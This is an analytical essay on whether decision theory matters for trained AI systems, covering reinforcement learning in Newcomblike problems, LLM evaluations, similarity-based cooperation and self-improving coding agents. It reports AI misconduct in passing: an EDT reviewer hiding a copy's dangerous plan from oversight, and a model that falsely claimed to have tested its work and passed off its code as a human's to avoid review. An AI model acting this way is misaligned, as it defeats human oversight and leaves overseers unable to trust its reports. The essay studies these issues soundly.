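A machine-learning researcher raised an objection in the discussion of Bensinger's 2018 post. The researcher was fairly confident that updateless decision theory and logical induction don't help anyone understand AlphaGo, which played Go, or OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. Ordinary knowledge of machine learning explains those systems much better. The researcher expected the same to be true of the first powerful AI systems, but with less confidence.

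Even if there is an ideal way to reason, as Carnot's engine is the ideal heat engine, people would have to discover it, understand it in depth and use it to improve machine learning before somebody built powerful AI another way. The researcher thought this unlikely, especially if powerful AI was close. The first such systems probably wouldn't be far above human level. Direct work on aligning trained systems might then make them safe enough to help finish the theory before anyone built much stronger ones.

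This objection can hold even if the theory is useful. The researcher found it plausible both that aligning AI far beyond human ability would take understanding this deep and that it wouldn't. The disagreement is mostly about what to do first. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy had expressed similar doubts about MIRI's programme in 2017, and thought training systems to reason as people do was more promising.

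Another participant replied that anyone building a system like AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, draws heavily on probability theory, game theory and causal decision theory (CDT), so the newer theory might one day matter as much. The researcher agreed that the prediction would be wrong if that happened, but would be surprised if it happened soon. The history supports the researcher's view on timing, since von Neumann and Morgenstern published their theory of games in 1944, more than seventy years before AlphaZero.

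A third commenter thought that an algorithm's designer doesn't need the concept of a decision. The designer can work out whether algorithm A does better than algorithm B in a given situation. If other agents respond to the algorithm itself, the designer can look for fixed points, meaning behaviour that stays the same once everyone has responded to it. This is good advice when designers can list the situations in advance and agree on how to score them, but it helps less with an AI that will act in situations nobody has listed, which is the case Soares and Fallenstein started from.

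A commercial version of the objection appeared in a much older forum exchange. It held that if bad decision theory makes machines fail, nobody will buy them, so developers will fix the problem. This reasoning works for failures that customers notice, but an AI that gives in to threats from an agent that can predict its behavior might satisfy customers for years before it encounters such an agent.

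MIRI didn't finish the theory before large language models arrived. In 2024 the institute put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, and its agent foundations team left. Demski and some of the others have continued the work elsewhere.

### Must an advanced AI maximise expected utility?

One way to defend the argument is to claim that any sufficiently capable system will come to maximise expected utility, however it was made. A theory of ideal maximisers would then apply to trained systems too.

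The usual support for this claim is a representation theorem, which shows that an agent behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function if its preferences meet four conditions. It must be able to compare any two options. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C. Adding the same chance of a third outcome to two gambles must not change which one it prefers. Finally, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer a gamble between A and C to a certain B when the chance of A is high enough.

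An agent that breaks these conditions can supposedly fall victim to a money pump. Suppose it prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot. It will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the apple it started with, three pennies poorer. According to the argument, a capable AI wouldn't let this happen, so it will meet the conditions.

The argument has gaps at every stage. Nobody has found a money pump for an agent that breaks the fourth condition. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid even the smallest chance of some terrible outcome, but this doesn't guarantee it a loss.

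A capable AI also might not protect itself against money pumps that nobody will use. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce the same kind of circular preferences as the fruit trader's. Consistency also takes computation that might be better used for learning to detect fraud, and calculating expected utilities over a detailed model of the world takes more computation than any real system has.

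One of these drawbacks applies directly to a seed AI. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and considers building a successor with consistent preferences that prefers A to C. The successor would give up resources to exchange C for A, even though its parent considers A worse than C.

Even if the conclusion were true, it would help little in predicting what an AI will do, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. The fruit trader could be an agent that values bananas most at one o'clock, carrots most at two and apples most at three. A prediction also requires some knowledge of the AI's goals, which the theorem doesn't provide.

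It seems right to make the weaker claim that competition will push AI systems towards consistency in the situations they meet often, particularly where others would profit from their inconsistency. But this gives little support to the case for a new decision theory. A CDT agent can meet all four conditions and still pay the extortionist in Counterfactual Blackmail. EDT agents also maximise expected utility and differ from CDT agents only in how they calculate it, so we can't predict from the pressure to be consistent which theory a trained system will follow.

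A trained system may not follow any decision theory consistently. The derivation of Son-of-CDT, the rule a causal decision theory (CDT) agent would install in its successor, assumes the agent applies CDT to every choice, including choices about its own code. A trained system might take one box in Newcomb's problem, defect against its copy in a prisoner's dilemma, and edit code using habits it learned from neither.

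### What reinforcement learning rewards

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives rewards and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to high rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied what happens when the rewards depend on both what the system does and how it tends to act.

They give the example of self-driving cars. Suppose an experiment has a car drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others, at random, and other drivers don't know which kind of day it is. The experiment might well favour careful driving. But once thousands of these cars are on the road and everyone knows they avoid risks, people start cutting in front of them. Careful driving then takes much longer than it did in the experiment and loses some of its safety benefit.

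Bell and colleagues focus on value-based learners, which keep a running estimate of how much reward each action brings. Such a learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries others. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p that the learner takes only the opaque box, and fills that box with probability p. The opaque box is worth 10 when full, and the transparent one is worth 5. Taking only the opaque box therefore brings 10p on average, and taking both brings 10p + 5.

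| How often the learner takes one box | Average reward when it takes one | Average reward when it takes both | Average over all its choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Half the time | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Never | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The last column equals 5 + 5p, so the best policy is to always take one box. But whatever the learner's current policy, it will estimate that taking both boxes yields 5 more. It therefore takes both boxes increasingly often, the predictor fills the box less often, and the learner ends up with 5 instead of 10.

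Bell and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. If a value-based learner's estimates become accurate, it increasingly takes the action it rates highest, and it settles on a policy, then every action in that policy must be the best available, given that others expect the policy. Philosophers call such a policy ratifiable. Two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy in this version of Newcomb's problem. In a symmetric game between learners that share a policy, the ratifiable policies are the Nash equilibria, where neither player gains by deviating alone. Two copies of such a learner in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma can therefore settle only on defection, even though nobody programmed them with CDT.

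A learner that always took one box and stopped experimenting could avoid this indefinitely, because it would never discover that taking both pays more. The kind of predictor also matters. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) reported that unmodified learning algorithms reached the "maximum expected utility" solution in Newcomb's problem, which usually means taking one box.

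The two results are compatible if the predictors differ. Suppose the predictor foresees each separate choice with 90% accuracy, and the payoffs are as in the table. When the learner takes one box, it gets 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average. When it takes both, it gets 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6, so one box has the higher average in its own records. In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor knows the learner's general habits but not what it will do this time, so it can't foresee when the learner will experiment with taking both boxes. They consider their version more realistic for AI, because a program can make choices that look random even when the odds are known.

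In some problems, a learner cannot settle on one action. In Death in Damascus, a man will die if he is in the same city as Death tomorrow, and Death has predicted where he will go. A learner that always favours one action, except when experimenting, keeps switching between actions. Bell and colleagues also tested a learner whose choices become less random over time, using a version in which the best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time and stay in Damascus otherwise. Across at least 20,000 runs at each setting, the learner reliably reached this policy if its randomness decreased slowly enough. But in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a loss is ten times as bad as a win is good, against an opponent that plays the same way as the learner, all five runs they plotted kept cycling.

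These are simple learners, and the results don't cover policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly and which developers commonly use on language models. Bell and colleagues suggest one possible remedy, having the system estimate the value of whole policies instead of separate actions, but they don't know how practical this would be. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) also addresses Newcomb's problem, taking the view that both CDT and EDT misrepresent its causal structure.

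Many AI systems get their reward from a person or another AI that grades their work. Oesterheld (2019) points out that the behavior of such a system depends on both the decision theory it uses to get a high grade and the one its overseer uses to assign the grade. Suppose the overseer grades choices in Newcomb's problem before anyone opens the box, and calculates their value as an evidential theorist would. Even a CDT agent that cared only about its grade would take one box, because doing so would cause it to get a higher grade. If the overseer calculated value as a causal theorist would, the agent would take both boxes.

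Language models also learn to predict text, including text that looks like their own output, before reinforcement learning begins. In the theory of Meulemans and colleagues, agents that predict themselves this way reason according to EDT. So the first stage of training might favour EDT, and the reinforcement learning stage CDT. It isn't obvious which influence should be stronger, and this probably varies from model to model.

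### What language models say they would do

Researchers at Anthropic tested language models on variations of Newcomb's problem in 2022 and found that the models tended to take one box. They cared about this because developers hope to use AI systems to check one another's work. An EDT agent reviewing a dangerous plan written by another copy of itself might keep quiet about the danger if it wants such plans to succeed, because its silence is evidence that other copies will keep quiet when they review its plans.

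In 2024, Oesterheld and co-authors published a dataset that, like DTBench, tests both a model's understanding of decision theories and its own attitudes. Models that understood the theories better tended to favour EDT's answers when asked what they would do themselves. General ability still predicted a model's preferences after the researchers controlled for how well it understood the particular scenario. This is evidence against the explanation that all models lean towards EDT and the better ones are just better at identifying its answer.

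Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports the same pattern in the company's recent models. Models also agreed more with EDT when they had more computing time for each question.

The trend is unusually consistent across Anthropic's models, where the correlation between skill at decision theory and disagreement with CDT's answers is 0.97. Across OpenAI's models, it is 0.55. If better reasoning alone led models away from CDT, the two figures would probably be closer. Some people suspect that Anthropic trains more heavily on LessWrong or text influenced by it, but nobody outside the company seems to know.

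It may also be wrong to describe the models as preferring EDT. At its highest effort setting, Mythos 5 mentioned functional decision theory (FDT) in most of its transcripts, and in 102 of them it worked out what FDT or a close relative would recommend. In 90 of these, it concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always gave their answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT and not EDT, and it gave FDT's answer in 10. Its choices therefore matched FDT in 100 of the 102 transcripts and EDT in 92. No expert had checked what FDT recommends on these questions, so these figures rely on the model's own reading of the theory.

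One transcript shows why such answers are hard to interpret. Mythos 5 considers the message about the scandal in Evidential Blackmail and refuses to pay, correctly explaining that paying can't affect whether there is a scandal. But it also identifies the problem as one from the literature, recalls which answer Yudkowsky and Soares defend, and writes "The expected answer: No." Anthropic acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested may have influenced the result. A model that remembers the answer may also understand the reasoning behind it, but this test can't establish whether it does.

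Answers to some attitude questions also depend on things other than which decision theory the model favours. A comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of the system card for an earlier Claude model, describes a question in which an engineer named Alice asks an assistant whether her machine-learning program will behave as desired. The assistant notices that the program will produce a system that acts more like a CDT agent than an EDT agent, and the question is whether it must warn her. Claude Opus 4.7 said no four times out of four. This counts as a CDT answer, but someone who favours EDT could also think that Alice didn't need a warning.

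In an informal experiment from early 2026, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, seven leading models all took one box in the standard problem. ("Thirder" refers to an answer to a separate puzzle about probability.) The experimenter then reduced the large prize from $1,000,000 to $1,001. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, taking one box is now worth 0.99 × $1,001, or about $991, and taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001, or about $1,010. EDT now recommends taking both boxes, as CDT already did.

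DeepSeek's model did this calculation and switched to two boxes, and Moonshot's Kimi also switched. Grok got the same figures and still took one box, which looks more like repeating a familiar answer than applying EDT. Taking one box would be right only if the predictor were more than about 99.95% accurate. In the Smoking Lesion, where a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, every model that gave a personal answer chose to smoke. FDT and CDT recommend this, and so does EDT if the tickle defence works.

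The experimenter asked each model only a few questions, some of them from a personal account, and warned that the wording might have affected the answers. That warning seems justified, because in another informal test Claude Fable took both boxes when asked in the ordinary way but took one when instructed to ignore the consensus among philosophers. A preference that depends on such a small change in the prompt is weak evidence of what the model would do with real money.

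### What they do in a game

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* comes closer to testing behaviour. In its experiment, nine language models played a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma and were told how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Each model made ten choices at each level. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

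Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, even 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher levels. GPT-4o chose roughly at random throughout.

The written reasoning of the models that cooperated was mostly about maximising their own score, and seldom about the total for both players, which suggests that they weren't cooperating out of kindness. At high similarity, their reasoning was that the other player would probably make the same choice. GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning tended to treat the other player as a separate agent whose choice it couldn't affect, as CDT does.

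The models also had to decide what a score of 70% meant. Some treated it as the probability that the other player makes the same choice. Most of these models assumed that the other player would otherwise defect, but a few assumed that it would otherwise do the opposite of what they did. Under the first assumption, with the payoffs from the earlier game against a copy, cooperating is worth 2b and defecting is worth 1, where b is the probability of a match, so cooperating is better when b exceeds 0.5. Under the second assumption, the threshold is 0.75, as it was for an imperfect copy. Two models could therefore follow the same theory and receive the same score but make different choices.

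The experimenters also developed a theory of equilibrium for players that reason in this way. If the similarity b is zero, the theory gives the ordinary Nash equilibria. If the players are exact copies, it gives the best outcome they can reach by all using the same strategy. In between, each player falls short of that best outcome by at most R × (1 − bⁿ⁻¹), where R is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs and n is the number of players. With R = 3 and b = 0.95, two players lose at most 0.15 each, but ten could lose as much as 1.11 each, so even close similarity guarantees much less in a larger group. The models also had great difficulty cooperating in games with more than two players.

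Some of the cooperation had very little basis. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when told only that a similarity score existed but wasn't available. Gemini and Claude responded to scores that were pure noise. It made almost no difference whether a score came from a test of moral dilemmas, a personality test or no test at all. When models read the other player's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity for themselves, they consistently rated it high.

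This seems like a real weakness. If an agent cooperates with another because their reasoning sounds alike, a program could copy that style of reasoning and then defect. Under logical decision theories, whether to cooperate depends on whether the other player's choice actually varies with one's own, not on whether the two sound alike. The models apparently aren't good at telling when choices are linked in this way. The games were also described in a prompt, with no money at stake, so the results show only what models choose in hypothetical games.

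### Self-improvement by testing

Trained systems have also changed what self-improvement looks like. The original Gödel machine would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was worthwhile. The Darwin Gödel Machine, introduced in 2025, replaces the proof with a test. A coding agent edits its own program, and the system tries the new version on a set of programming tasks. The system keeps a growing family tree of versions and favours those with higher scores when choosing which to modify next.

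In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a flaw in that way of choosing. An agent's score on programming tasks doesn't reliably predict how good its descendants will be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agent A solves 50% of the tasks and its descendants average 52%, while agent B solves 45% and its descendants average 60%. A search that favours high scores will keep modifying A, even though modifying B would produce better agents on average.

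Their system instead estimates an agent's potential from the scores of its descendants. They show that, given the exact potential, the system could reproduce the choices of an ideal Gödel machine. Using estimates, it found better coding agents than earlier methods on two benchmarks, in less time. On another benchmark, its best agent outperformed a leading human-designed agent when both used the language model GPT-5 mini.

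This approach avoids the Löbian obstacle because no version has to prove that its successor reasons correctly. It also makes mistakes easier to undo, since older versions remain in the tree. But the tests measure programming, so a version that would pay every extortionist could get an excellent score and become the ancestor of all later ones. Wang and colleagues show that programming scores don't reliably indicate even how good an agent is as a starting point for more improvement, and there is less reason to expect those scores to indicate how it would bargain.

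The agents in such systems also don't choose the standard the search uses to judge them. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that whatever carries out a modification must stay fixed during it. The Gödel machine fixes the background assumptions of its proofs, and systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine fix their benchmark. In the comparison with GPT-5 mini, the two agents also shared a language model, so the search had improved only the program around it. These systems differ greatly from a seed AI that can revise every part of itself, including its standard for what counts as better.

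The AI companies' own development work is harder to classify. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was still well below its human engineers at AI research and that its capabilities were improving at the expected rate. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reached a consistent conclusion. These judgements can go out of date within months. Anthropic also described Mythos 5 investigating a new way to steer a model's behaviour and strengthening a set of automated tests from a single prompt, and it trains its models partly on text that other models generated. So AI already contributes to its successors' training data and to the tools people use to examine them, but people still decide what to build and whether to release it.

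Anthropic also lists some failures, including that the model said it had tested work from start to finish when it hadn't, and that on another occasion it tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. These failures matter because an AI that helps to test its successor has to be honest about the tests. They have nothing to do with Newcomb's problem, and a better decision theory wouldn't make an AI honest.

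### How training affects the five arguments

The no-self-correction argument is weakened the most for now, because it concerns an agent that uses its own decision theory to choose its successor, and today people make most of those choices with the help of benchmarks. The argument would be strong again if an AI came to set the standard for judging changes as well as propose them. Training already creates a similar problem, because a developer who rewards a system in games against copies of itself may unintentionally move it towards CDT, and ordinary benchmarks would not reveal this.

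The premise of the specification argument also holds for trained systems, since tests can't cover every situation they will meet. The proposed remedy is less convincing. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formal definition of the best decision so that programmers could design approximations to it, but developers now leave most of that design to training. They could still use a definition to grade a model's choices in small games where someone can calculate the right answer, but they would first need to settle which answer is right. Training therefore hasn't removed the disagreement between CDT and its rivals.

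The clarity argument is weaker for designing trained systems but holds up reasonably well for diagnosing them. Bell and colleagues used ratifiability, an idea from philosophical decision theory, to work out what certain learners can and can't learn. Their work shows that decision theory can help explain trained systems. It doesn't vindicate newer theories such as UDT, though, because philosophers knew about ratifiability long before anyone proposed UDT.

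In a recent discussion of MIRI's reasons, one participant argued that people who want to predict AI behaviour need only basic facts about decision theories, not a more sophisticated theory. Another replied that nobody understands the everyday cases better than the extreme ones, and that mathematicians study extreme cases because they are often easier. The experiments on similarity seem to support the second participant. No existing theory gives a precise answer for what two programs should do when they agree on 80% of a questionnaire, which is an everyday question for AI agents.

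Training does little to weaken the exploitation argument. Anyone who has a trained model's file can copy it and test it with fake threats, and many of the agents it meets may run on the same model. Some models will also cooperate because of a meaningless score, which gives others another way to exploit them.

According to the safety-margin argument, designers should understand a stronger decision theory than the one their AI uses. This was easier when designers expected to know which theory their AI would use. Developers can meet some of Yudkowsky's conditions for a safe CDT agent by giving a trained model a limited task and denying it access to its own weights, but they don't yet have a reliable way to control what it thinks about.
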